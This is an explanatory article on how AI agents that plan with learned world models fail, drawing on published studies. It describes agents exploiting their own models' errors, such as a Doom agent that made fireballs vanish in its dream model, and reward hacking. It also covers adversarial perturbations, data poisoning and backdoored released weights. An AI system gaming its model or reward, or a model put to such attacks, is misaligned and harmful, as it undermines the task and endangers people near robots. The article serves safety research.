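# Robustness and vulnerability of AI systems that rely on learned world models

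## What is a learned world model, and who or what can exploit its errors?

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next if an agent takes a given action. The agent may be a robot arm, a driving system or a program that plays a video game. The model lets the agent compare the predicted results of different actions before taking any of them, which is useful when a wrong move wastes time or breaks something.

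*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) popularised the current form of the idea. It split an agent into three networks. The first compressed each video frame into a short vector, the second predicted the next vector from the current one and the chosen action, and the third, with only 867 parameters, picked the actions. The full agent averaged 906 on a car-racing game that counts as solved at an average of 900, while a version without the predictive network averaged 632. Ha and Schmidhuber also trained an agent for a second game entirely inside the model's predictions, then moved it to the real game.

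### One time step through a world model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the safety literature, define a world model by two functions. In slightly simplified notation they are

$$s_t = e_\theta(o_{\le t}, a_{<t}), \qquad (s_{t+1}, r_t) \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

An encoder turns the observations $o$ and actions $a$ so far into a latent state $s_t$, a compact internal vector that represents the situation. A predictor takes the latent state and a candidate action and gives a probability distribution over the next latent state and the reward $r_t$, a number that scores how well the task is going. Training sets the parameters $\theta$. To predict further ahead, the system feeds each predicted state back into the predictor, producing a sequence called a rollout.

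A world model differs from related components in that it takes an action as an input. A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to its action, and it does not predict what the action will do. A value function condenses the expected future reward into one number and cannot be unrolled step by step.

A latent state summarizes the past, and the training objective determines what the summary includes. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but still differ in a variable the agent needs to choose a safe action. For example, a table-wiping robot might predict its reward accurately from a latent state that omits a glass near the table's edge.

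### The Dreamer architecture

The Dreamer agents, a line of reinforcement-learning systems that learn from predicted experience, show how the two functions work in practice. Their first three generations use a recurrent state-space model, a design that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced for an earlier agent called PlaNet. The design divides the latent state into a deterministic part $h_t$, which carries memory, and a random part $z_t$. In the version of Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, known as DreamerV3, one time step runs as follows:

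1. A recurrent network updates the memory from the previous state and action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
2. From memory alone, the model predicts the random part: $\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$. This is the prior.
3. The new observation $x_t$ arrives, and the encoder produces a corrected version: $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$. This is the posterior.
4. From $h_t$ and $z_t$ together, the model predicts the reward and whether the episode continues, and reconstructs the observation.

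When a robot arm pushes a cup, the prior predicts that the cup will be a little further along the table, and the posterior corrects that position to match the camera image. Hafner and colleagues compare the design to a non-linear version of the Kalman filter, the standard tracking method that alternates between predicting and correcting.

Training penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prior and the posterior. One term pulls the prior towards the posterior, which improves predictions. A second term, with a tenth of the weight, pulls the posterior towards the prior, which makes the encoder's output easier to predict. If this second pull goes too far, the encoder discards so much information that prediction becomes trivial. DreamerV3 therefore switches both terms off once the divergence falls below a small threshold.

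In the PlaNet experiments, good planning required a state with both deterministic and random parts. Without the deterministic part, the state has trouble retaining information over many steps. The random part allows it to represent more than one possible future.

During a rollout, the model receives no observations, so it predicts each state using only the prior, and errors in one predicted state carry over uncorrected into the next. DreamerV3 limits its imagined rollouts to 16 steps and uses a separate network to estimate the rewards beyond them.

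### Two kinds of uncertainty

The prior is a distribution, and its spread can have two causes. Some of it is irreducible (the technical word is aleatoric): the world itself is random, and no amount of data would tell the model how a tossed coin will land. The rest is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge or data and shrinks as the model gets more of the right experience. For a single predicted quantity $y$ the two add up:

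$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \theta]\big).$$

Here $\theta$ ranges over the parameter settings that are plausible given the training data. The first term is the randomness that each model predicts. The second measures epistemic uncertainty as the disagreement among the models' average predictions.

A single trained network has only one setting of $\theta$, so it can't be used to measure the second term directly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Dreamer's random part as capturing uncertainty, which is fair for outcomes that varied in the training data. In a situation the data never covered, the network still predicts a spread of outcomes, but that spread may be narrow and centered on the wrong outcome. The PlaNet paper listed overconfident predictions outside the training distribution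 among the main difficulties of planning with learned models. A common remedy is to train several models separately on the same task, called an ensemble, and use their disagreement as a proxy for the second term.

### The main families

World models differ mostly in what they predict. The families overlap, and a single system can belong to more than one.

- Latent models, such as PlaNet and DreamerV3, predict a compact state learned for the task, which makes rollouts cheap but leaves people unable to see directly what the state has kept.
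- MuZero, a game-playing program, predicts only what its search needs (rewards, values and likely good moves) and never reconstructs an observation.
- Video models generate the future as images: Genie 3, which Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026), in *Project Genie*, present as a general-purpose model, produces interactive environments, and Cosmos is NVIDIA's series for robots and vehicles.
- Joint-embedding models, such as V-JEPA 2 and DINO-WM, predict the features that a vision network would extract from a future frame and skip the pixels.
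- World-action models, such as DreamZero, generate both the robot's next actions and a prediction of the resulting future.

In the last family, the model and the policy are not clearly separate. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) classes a world-action model as a policy that couples action generation with prediction, and notes that it need not contain a separate world model when it runs. Without one, there may be no independent predictor to check the action against. *Cosmos 3* (NVIDIA, 2026) combines a video generator, an action-conditioned predictor and a world-action model in one network.

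### Three uses

The most direct use is planning at run time. A planner searches over action sequences and picks the one whose predicted outcome scores best. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, gave a robot arm an image of the goal and had the planner look for actions that minimise

$$\|P(a_{1:T}; s_t) - s_{\text{goal}}\|_1,$$

the distance between the predicted latent state after $T$ steps and the latent state of the goal image. The planner draws random action sequences, keeps those with the smallest predicted distance, draws new ones around them and repeats. The arm executes the first action, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. With 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, one action took 16 seconds to compute. In two laboratories absent from the training data, the arm picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%, with ten trials per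 object in each laboratory.

Engineers usually write that distance by hand after training, which adds a second source of error. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) object in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* that a hand-written distance treats an implausible goal the same as a likely one. Their planner, S-JEPA, instead scores actions by the probability the model assigns to the goal, given those actions. On a real robot arm, it completed 85 of 100 trials, compared with 60 for a planner using the hand-written distance.

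A world model can also be used to train a policy. The training algorithm generates imagined rollouts, scores them with the predicted rewards and adjusts the policy to score higher. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) applies this method in Dreamer 4, which replaces the recurrent state-space model with a transformer that predicts compressed video. The agent learned from recorded play of the video game Minecraft, without interacting with the game during training. It was the first to obtain diamonds this way, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. A policy trained in a world model may never query the model once it is in use, but it can keep false regularities it learned from the model.

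In the third use, the model stands in for the real world while someone tests a finished policy, and it doesn't choose any actions. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) fine-tuned Google's Veo video model to generate what four robot cameras would show, ran eight versions of a policy inside it, and compared the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked the versions accurately on familiar tasks, although its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. The ranking matters most when choosing between policies, so *GigaWorld-1* (2026) makes the correlation between predicted and real success rates a key measure of such a simulator. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies.

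Such figures hold for the policies tested. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits a modelling artefact.

### Optimiser, environment, attacker

Every world model has errors, most of which do no harm because no decision depends on them. A harmless error can become a failure in three ways.

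An agent's own optimiser can exploit errors in its learned world model. A planner or training algorithm searches for the behaviour with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to favour actions that the model overrates. This is called model exploitation, and it can happen without an attacker or any change in the environment.

Changes in the environment can cause distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. The agent then enters regions where the model predicts poorly. Developers typically freeze a latent world model after training, and *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) observes that planning can then fail once the model's predictions become inaccurate. Even moving a camera may be enough to cause problems. The V-JEPA 2 team tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked across their experiments.

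An attacker can also search for the error deliberately, and the optimiser may well make the attack easier. If a small change to the camera image makes a dangerous plan score best, the planner will select that plan by itself.

The evidence needed to show that a system is safe depends on which of the three is at work. If a robot copes with random camera noise, that is some evidence that it can handle changed conditions, but very little evidence that it can withstand an attacker who computes the worst possible noise. It is even less evidence that the robot can withstand an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. For this reason, Wang and colleagues do not accept tests against random corruption as evidence against adaptive attackers in their safety survey.

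### What an attacker controls and knows

*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies possible points of attack throughout a system's life, and three of them matter most here. An attacker may alter the camera images, laser-scanner readings, or spoken or written instructions that the system receives at run time. An attacker may also slip examples into the training data. And because many developers start from a model that someone else has published, an attacker may tamper with released weights, for example to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

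Attackers differ in their knowledge of the model as well as their access to it. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients, which show how each input value affects the output. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model. White-box attacks are realistic when a model's weights are public. NVIDIA published the weights of Cosmos 3, including a version trained as a robot policy, so anyone can download and study them. If a company fine-tunes such a model and keeps the result private, attackers don't have the exact parameters, but they still have those of a closely related model.

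The best-studied attack on inputs is the adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make a model fail. For an image $x$ the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model, $\delta$ is the change to the image and $L$ measures the failure the attacker wants. The budget $\epsilon$ caps the change to any single pixel value. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each one move by at most eight steps, which people often fail to notice. The power of the method comes from numbers. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, the size V-JEPA 2 uses on the robot arm, has 196,608 values, and a white-box attacker can use the gradient to push all of them in a harmful direction at once. Success rates mean little without the budget, since a larger $\epsilon$ makes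 the attacker's task easier.

The choice of $L$ matters as much. An attacker usually wants an image classifier to output a wrong label, but an attack on a world model could target the predicted state, the ranking of candidate plans or the robot's final action. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. Wang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state in every attack report how far along this chain the effect was shown to reach, up to physical harm and damage that persists after the model is updated. By their standard, changing the predicted pixels alone does not count as a successful attack on control.

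## Why do agents exploit the errors of their own world models?

Every prediction contains some error, and an error that makes a plan look better makes the planner more likely to pick it. The chosen plan therefore tends to be overrated, even when the model is right on average across plans.

Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Decision theorists call it the optimizer's curse. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes it as an inequality:

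$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a X_a\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[X_a].$$

Here $X_a$ is the noisy score of action $a$. The left side is the average of the highest score, and the right side is the highest average score of any single action. The overview illustrates the gap with an agent that can either stop, for a reward of 0, or enter a state that offers many actions. Each of those actions gives a random reward that averages −0.1, so stopping is the better choice. But with so many random rewards, some are well above zero, and a learning algorithm that relies on the highest one may enter the state instead of stopping.

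### How much a search inflates its own result

Suppose a robot can choose among several plans that would all work equally well. The model's error on each plan is independent of the others and follows a normal distribution with an average of zero. The best-looking plan is then overrated by the following amounts on average:

| Plans compared | Average overrating, in standard deviations of the error |
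|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The overrating comes entirely from choosing among plans, because the prediction for a plan picked at random is correct on average. The overrating grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of plans, so a search over 1,000 plans inflates its result only about twice as much as a search over ten. Many of the V-JEPA 2 planner's 800 candidates resemble one another, which reduces the overrating, but its repeated rounds of search add to it.

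In this example the robot loses nothing, since all the plans are equally good. If the plans differ in quality, the search still helps, but less than the model predicts. If the true values of 100 plans and the model's errors each have a standard deviation of one unit, the best-looking plan will appear about 3.5 units better than the average plan but will really be about 1.8 units better.

Serious harm begins when the model is much less accurate about some plans than about others. In an example with 100 plans, 90 resemble the training data, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten are unfamiliar, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. If all 100 plans are equally good, the plan the model rates highest is an unfamiliar one more than 99% of the time. If every unfamiliar plan is instead half a unit worse than the familiar ones, the planner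 still picks an unfamiliar plan about nine times in ten, and it does worse than a planner that never considered them.

*SAFER* (Qu, Huang et al., 2026) describes the same problem in driving. Records of competent drivers contain few cases of braking late or pulling out early, so a world model trained on them makes unreliable predictions about these manoeuvres. A planner looking for an improvement on ordinary driving will consider these manoeuvres and tend to select the ones the model overrates. Trying them would correct the model by adding the bad results to its training data, but on a public road those results may be crashes.

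Exploitation is especially hard to avoid in offline learning, where the agent has only recorded data and cannot collect more. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the subject, describes how optimisation can lead a policy towards unfamiliar states and actions because the model wrongly predicts high returns there. *RENEW* (2026), which proposes a way to repair exploited models, starts from the same observation.

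Training a policy inside a world model gives the model's errors even more influence than using the model to choose from a list of plans. Training updates the policy repeatedly, and each update can move it further toward exploiting a systematic error. For example, if a model tends to show an object in the gripper whenever the fingers close, training will reward closing the fingers. *WoVR* (2026), a method for training robot policies in generated video, warns that reinforcement learning on hallucinated rollouts gives the policy an incentive to exploit such errors instead of making progress on the task. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, names model exploitation as the characteristic failure of using world models to produce or rehearse behaviour.

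### How errors grow over a rollout

The errors that a planner compares are errors about whole rollouts, and these can be much larger than the error in a single prediction. Suppose a model mispredicts an object's position by up to $\epsilon$ at each step, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by a factor $L$. After $t$ steps the total error can reach

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{t-1}).$$

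With an error of 1 millimetre per step and $L = 1$, the prediction can be off by 16 millimetres after 16 steps. With $L = 1.2$, as might happen with a pole tipping over, the error can reach 87 millimetres. With $L = 0.8$, as with a ball settling in a bowl, it never exceeds 5 millimetres. The same model can therefore be adequate for one task and useless for another. In practice the error per step may also grow, because the model receives its own slightly wrong predictions as inputs, and these may be unlike anything in its training data.

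*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* points out that when a policy trains in imagination, the world model's errors compound along the trajectories the policy itself chooses.

In *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion*, Palenicek, Lutter and Peters (2022) isolated the effect of model errors by running the same algorithm with rollouts from a learned model and with rollouts from the exact simulator. The algorithm, value expansion, uses rollouts to improve the estimates of future reward from which the agent learns. The researchers tried rollouts of 1 to 30 steps on five simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each.

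With the exact simulator, longer rollouts generally helped, although the benefit levelled off after about ten steps. With the learned model, longer rollouts helped training on three tasks but badly hurt it on the other two, a hopping robot and a running one known as the half-cheetah. Rollouts beyond three to five steps made the agent slower to reach a given score on every task but the simplest. At 30 steps, the agent could not solve the half-cheetah task. Since the same rollout lengths caused no trouble with the exact simulator, the learned model's errors are the likely cause.

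### The Doom agent that trained in its own dream

The best-known demonstration of model exploitation comes from the second game Ha and Schmidhuber used, a scenario in a version of Doom. Monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs, which the agent has to dodge. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved at an average score above 750.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. They trained a network on these recordings to predict the next latent state and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted a 1,088-parameter policy to survive as long as possible inside the network's predictions, which the paper calls a dream.

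In early experiments, the policy learned to exploit errors in the world model in ways that are impossible in the real game. The agent moved so that the monsters never fired during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent's movements made it disappear.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons. First, the model only approximated the game and could not even keep the number of monsters right. Second, the policy received the predictive network's hidden state as an input. They compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory, which makes it easier to discover movements that steer the simulation itself. Later agents such as Dreamer also give the policy the model's latent state as an input.

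To make its errors harder to exploit, Ha and Schmidhuber raised the model's temperature, which controls how random its predictions are. At a low temperature the model almost always predicts the most likely next state, and raising the temperature makes unlikely states more common. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and tested each agent in the real game over 100 rollouts. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

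| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent scored almost perfectly in the dream but did slightly worse in the real game than a random policy, which averaged 210. Whatever the agent did, the network never produced the less likely futures in which a monster fires. Almost any policy could therefore survive without a clever exploit, and the agent had no reason to learn to dodge.

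At a temperature of 1.15 the dream was harder than the game. Fireballs moved less predictably, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. These conditions tend to defeat tricks that rely on the network's exact behaviour, but ordinary dodging still works. The agent averaged 1,092 in the real game, compared with 820 for the best entry on the public leaderboard at the time. At 1.30 the added randomness made the dream too hard to learn from well, and the score in the real game fell.

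The scores vary widely from one rollout to the next, so the table doesn't establish 1.15 as the exact optimum, but the overall pattern is much clearer. Someone who saw only the dream scores would have chosen a temperature of 0.10, which gave the worst result in reality. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify a good temperature because they tested the agents in the real game. Developers now more often limit exploitation with short rollouts and ensembles.

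### An accurate model can still control badly

A natural response to these failures is to demand a more accurate model. Accuracy usually means how well the model predicts the next state on recorded data that it did not see in training. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this measure and good control are separate goals, which they write as two optimisation problems:

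$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{a_{t:t+T}} \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i, a_i).$$

Training solves the problem on the left for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded next states $s_i'$ as likely as possible. The planner solves the problem on the right, choosing the actions with the most predicted reward. Training doesn't account for which states matter for the reward, so it treats a harmless error the same as one that ruins a plan.

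Lambert and colleagues deliberately damaged a working model to show that a planner's reward can fall even when the model's likelihood on validation data does not. They used the cart-pole task, in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. With the original model, the planner earned a reward of 176, close to expert level. The researchers then changed only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, using a search algorithm that looked for changes that would lower the reward, with a large penalty for any drop in validation likelihood. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the validation likelihood slightly improved.

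The damaged model led to almost the same planned actions as the original along an expert's trajectory, except around the 25th time step, where the difference peaked. A small error at that moment was enough to spoil control but barely affected an average over the whole dataset.

This was one model on one simple task, and the researchers had to search for a way to damage it. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce exactly this model, but the experiment proves that such models exist and that validation scores don't distinguish them from good ones. The same paper also tested 1,000 cart-pole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models that nobody had tampered with. Higher likelihood on data from expert trajectories tended to go with higher reward, but there was no clear relationship on data that covered the full range of states. Accuracy therefore gives some indication of how well a model will work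 for control, but only if the test data resemble what the agent will encounter.

Later research supports this conclusion. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys that research and reports that a model's predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions chosen using it.

The problem also affects world models used as test environments. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared the success of several versions of a robot policy in world models and in a conventional simulator, using matched starting conditions. Two of the world models, including one called Ctrl-World, systematically overestimated success. They overestimated it most for the weakest versions, which made bad policies look more like good ones. The paper suggests that a model trained mostly on successful demonstrations has few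 examples of failure to learn from, so its predictions stay optimistic when a policy starts to go wrong.

Better statistical checks do not necessarily help. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) studies the same problem in decisions based on statistical models more generally. It finds that good accuracy, stability and calibration do not rule out false gains, even if the data come from a randomised trial. Checking the chosen policy with another model trained on separate data is not enough in general either, because the two models may share the same wrong assumptions and overrate the same policy.

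Real outcomes are a stronger check. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) withholds a set of recorded outcomes from the optimiser, then reweights them to estimate what the new policy would have achieved. This avoids the winner's curse in the evaluation, but only works if the records contain enough examples of the actions the new policy would take. A policy that exploits a model's errors tends to take actions that the records lack. For a robot, the remaining option is usually to run the policy and measure the result.

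### What the simulation lemma guarantees

Theory offers a guarantee if one can assume a limit on the model's error in every situation. The basic result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It applies to a task with a known set of states and actions and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The effective horizon, $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that matter and also the highest total discounted reward that any policy can achieve.

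Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, and let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in its predicted reward. In this notation, the lemma limits the difference between a policy's real value $V$ and its value in the model $\hat V$:

$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The second term grows with the square of the horizon. At each step, a share $\delta$ of the probability may go to a wrong state, and each such mistake may lose all the remaining reward. A longer horizon therefore increases both the number of possible mistakes and the reward that can be lost to each one.

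Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this limit is too pessimistic for long horizons, because it counts some probability as going wrong more than once. They track how much the real and the predicted distributions over states still overlap. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\delta)^t$. With $\delta = 0.01$, at least 85% remains after 16 steps and 37% after 100. If the model predicts rewards perfectly, their result comes to

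$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{\delta\,h(h-1)}{1+\delta(h-1)}.$$

For an error of 0.01 and an effective horizon of 100, the original lemma allows the model to misjudge a policy's value by up to 99 out of a possible 100, which is almost no constraint. The improved version lowers this limit to about 50. Lobel and Parr construct a pair of two-state examples that reach the new limit exactly, which proves that no smaller limit can hold in general. So a model that never misplaces more than 1% of the probability can, in the worst case, misjudge a policy's value by about half of the maximum total reward.

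When an agent optimises using a learned world model, the policy it selects may fall short of the best policy by up to twice the error allowed for a single policy. This is because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the selected one.

The guarantee requires the error bound $\delta$ to hold everywhere, including in situations absent from the data, whereas a validation test measures average error on recorded situations. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes guarantees based on errors on sampled data. These need an extra term for how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected the data, so they weaken as the optimiser moves the policy away from the data.

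### Reversed rankings

The simulation lemma concerns the size of the model's errors, but choosing a good policy also depends on whether the model ranks policies correctly. If the model overestimates every policy's value by the same amount, the choice doesn't change. A much smaller error can lead to the wrong choice if it makes the worse of two policies look better.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, build their definition of model exploitation on this idea. Let $J(\pi)$ be the real value of policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ its value in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

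$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

Their main theorem states that, on a rich set of policies, every imperfect model is exploitable unless all policies rank the same in the model as in reality or all have equal value. A set is rich if it contains some policy and all slight variations of it.

The argument depends on how the two values change when the policy changes slightly. In a task with finitely many states, a policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state, so it can be treated as a point in a space. From any point, each value has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the two directions differ even a little, some small step raises the predicted value while lowering the real one. The policies before and after that step form a reversed pair.

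A model can avoid this only if the two directions agree at every point where both exist. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that a model that meets this condition ranks all policies correctly. The hard part of the proof is extending the agreement from a small region to the whole space, which they do by using the fact that a policy's value is a smooth function of its probabilities.

The theorem still applies when we consider only the policies within a fixed distance of the best one, however small that distance is, or only those that are almost deterministic. But the reversals it guarantees may be tiny. In two examples with three states, where the highest possible total reward is 10, the paper shows reversals of 0.3 and 2.

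### A comparison with reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores well on the reward function its designers wrote but badly on what they wanted. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues defined it as a case where two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Model exploitation involves the same kind of reversal, but between two models of the world. When the set of possible policies is rich enough, reward hacking is as unavoidable as model exploitation.

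When an agent chooses from a finite list of policies, theory offers a stronger guarantee for reward functions than for world models. Apart from degenerate cases, every reward function has a useful substitute that differs from it but never reverses its ranking of two policies, though the substitute may treat unequal policies as tied. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the same conditions do not guarantee such a substitute for a world model. Rewards are easier to analyse because a policy's value changes in proportion to them, whereas a change in the predicted dynamics alters which states the agent reaches and so affects every later step.

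This negative result is easy to overinterpret. The paper's counterexample has three policies: one earns the full reward under any dynamics, one earns nothing, and one falls in between. Every possible model ranks them correctly, so no substitute can rank them differently, but there is also no danger of exploitation.

A world model ranks a short list of policies correctly if their real values are all at least $g$ apart and its estimate of each value is off by less than $g/2$. Ranking eight finished robot policies is therefore much easier for a world model than serving as the environment for training a new one.

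### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals are unavoidable and mostly harmless, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also ask when a model can avoid large ones. They set a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and count a reversal only if reality prefers one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ while the model prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. Any such reversal requires the model to misjudge at least one of the two policies by more than $\varepsilon$. The limit from Lobel and Parr rules this out as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

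$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

If the tolerance is 1, which is the reward for one perfect step, the formula simplifies to $H = 1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A model error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate makes the horizon only about nine times as long. For a robot that chooses ten actions per second, the horizon grows from about one second to about ten.

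The small gain from reducing model error depends on keeping the tolerance fixed. If the designer instead accepts reversals of up to a tenth of the highest possible total, the tolerance grows with the horizon. The same limit then gives about 12 steps for an error of 0.01 and about 1,112 for an error of 0.0001, roughly 92 times as many. The fixed tolerance is more appropriate if a single mistake, such as a collision, is equally serious however long the task lasts.

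The safe horizon depends on the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards, so it is not the same as the number of steps in a rollout. An agent that predicts 15 steps and then adds a learned estimate of the rewards after that may still have an effective horizon of 100 steps.

The theorem also has several limits. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, while robots work with continuous positions and camera images. The error $\delta$ is the worst over all states and actions, so one badly modelled situation can determine the result even if the agent never reaches it. The measure also ignores how far off a prediction is. If an object will certainly stop at one point and the model predicts with certainty that it will stop a tiny distance away, the two distributions do not overlap and $\delta$ is 1. The formula would then allow a horizon of only 2 steps, although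 the error might not matter.

Beyond the safe horizon, large reversals are possible but not certain. The paper proves that some pair of models reaches the limit exactly, using an artificial task in which the model swaps the effects of two actions. A typical trained model may do much better.

### Evidence that exploitation can stay small

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) looked for exploitation in a working planner and found little. Their method starts from a few action sequences proposed by a trained policy and improves each one with a gradient step through the world model. Like the V-JEPA 2 planner, it replans after every action.

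The researchers ran the check with a version built on Dreamer, using a planning horizon of 15 steps. The task was Acrobot Swingup, in which a two-part pendulum with a motor at one joint must swing itself upright. Predicted and actual returns were close in tests on three random seeds, with ten episodes each. The researchers suggest that the short horizon limited errors and that constant replanning helped compensate for them.

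Another possible explanation is that the planner had few chances to find an exploitable error, because it searched little and every candidate was close to what the policy would have done anyway. It considered five candidates and improved each once, which took 75 evaluations of the world model per action. PlaNet, one of the systems it was compared with, used 120,000.

The result also comes from a single task on which the agent performed poorly, with an average score of 147 out of 1,000. Spieler and Behnke acknowledge that their models may be less accurate elsewhere. On a harder task, making a simulated dog run, they found that a related system, TD-MPC2, overestimated future rewards early in training and underestimated them later. In their tests, planning further ahead or running more rounds of optimisation sometimes reduced performance. They suggest that inaccuracies in the model may be the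 cause.

The dog task provides some support for replanning. Episodes tended to have lower returns when the agent misjudged future rewards more severely. This correlation was −0.74 when the policy acted alone, but weakened to −0.66 with a planner that sampled many action sequences and −0.59 with Dream-MPC. Spieler and Behnke think that replanning reduces the damage from errors, and that staying close to the policy's own actions keeps the planner away from situations the model wasn't trained on.

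Replanning replaces the predicted state with a fresh observation, so the errors of one rollout do not carry over into the next. But the model still contains the error that made an action look attractive, so the planner can make the same mistake each time. If a driving model overestimates how well late braking works, every new plan may delay braking a little longer, until the car no longer has room to stop.

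## How do world models fail when conditions differ from their training data?

A world model can fail even if no optimiser is searching for its errors. It learns from recordings of particular places, robots and behaviour, and it predicts less reliably when any of these change. Three distributions can shift separately:

$$p(o_t \mid w_t), \qquad p(w_{t+1} \mid w_t, a_t), \qquad p(a_t \mid w_t).$$

Here $w_t$ is the real situation, as opposed to the model's latent state. The first distribution describes how the situation looks to the cameras. New lighting or a moved camera changes how a scene looks, but its objects behave as before. The second describes how the world responds to an action. A full milk carton responds differently from an empty one, though the two may look the same. The third describes which actions the data contain in each situation, and it shifts whenever a planner evaluates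 an action that nobody recorded.

When a scene looks different from the training data, the encoder can infer the wrong latent state. If the physics has changed, the predictor can be wrong even when the latent state is right. Predictions can also be wrong in the same room and with the same robot used to collect the training data, if the robot takes an action that the data doesn't include.

### Why untried actions matter most

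A world model has to predict the results of actions the demonstrator didn't take, whereas a policy that imitates demonstrations mainly has to reproduce what the demonstrator did. A planner may use the model to evaluate hundreds of alternatives that no demonstrator would choose, and a developer who tests policies in it needs to know what the bad ones would do. Ordinary use therefore creates a shift away from the training data even if nothing around the robot has changed.

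Training may not teach a world model what happens when the action changes. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action $a = \mu(w)$ in a given situation $w$. The training loss then depends only on the predictions for the pairs $(w, \mu(w))$, so a model $g(w,a)$ that correctly predicts the outcome of every action fits the data no better than one that ignores $a$ and always predicts $g(w, \mu(w))$. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to motivate its work on models that respond too weakly to a change of action. Real demonstrations vary, so models do learn something about alternative actions, but mostly about small departures from competent behaviour.

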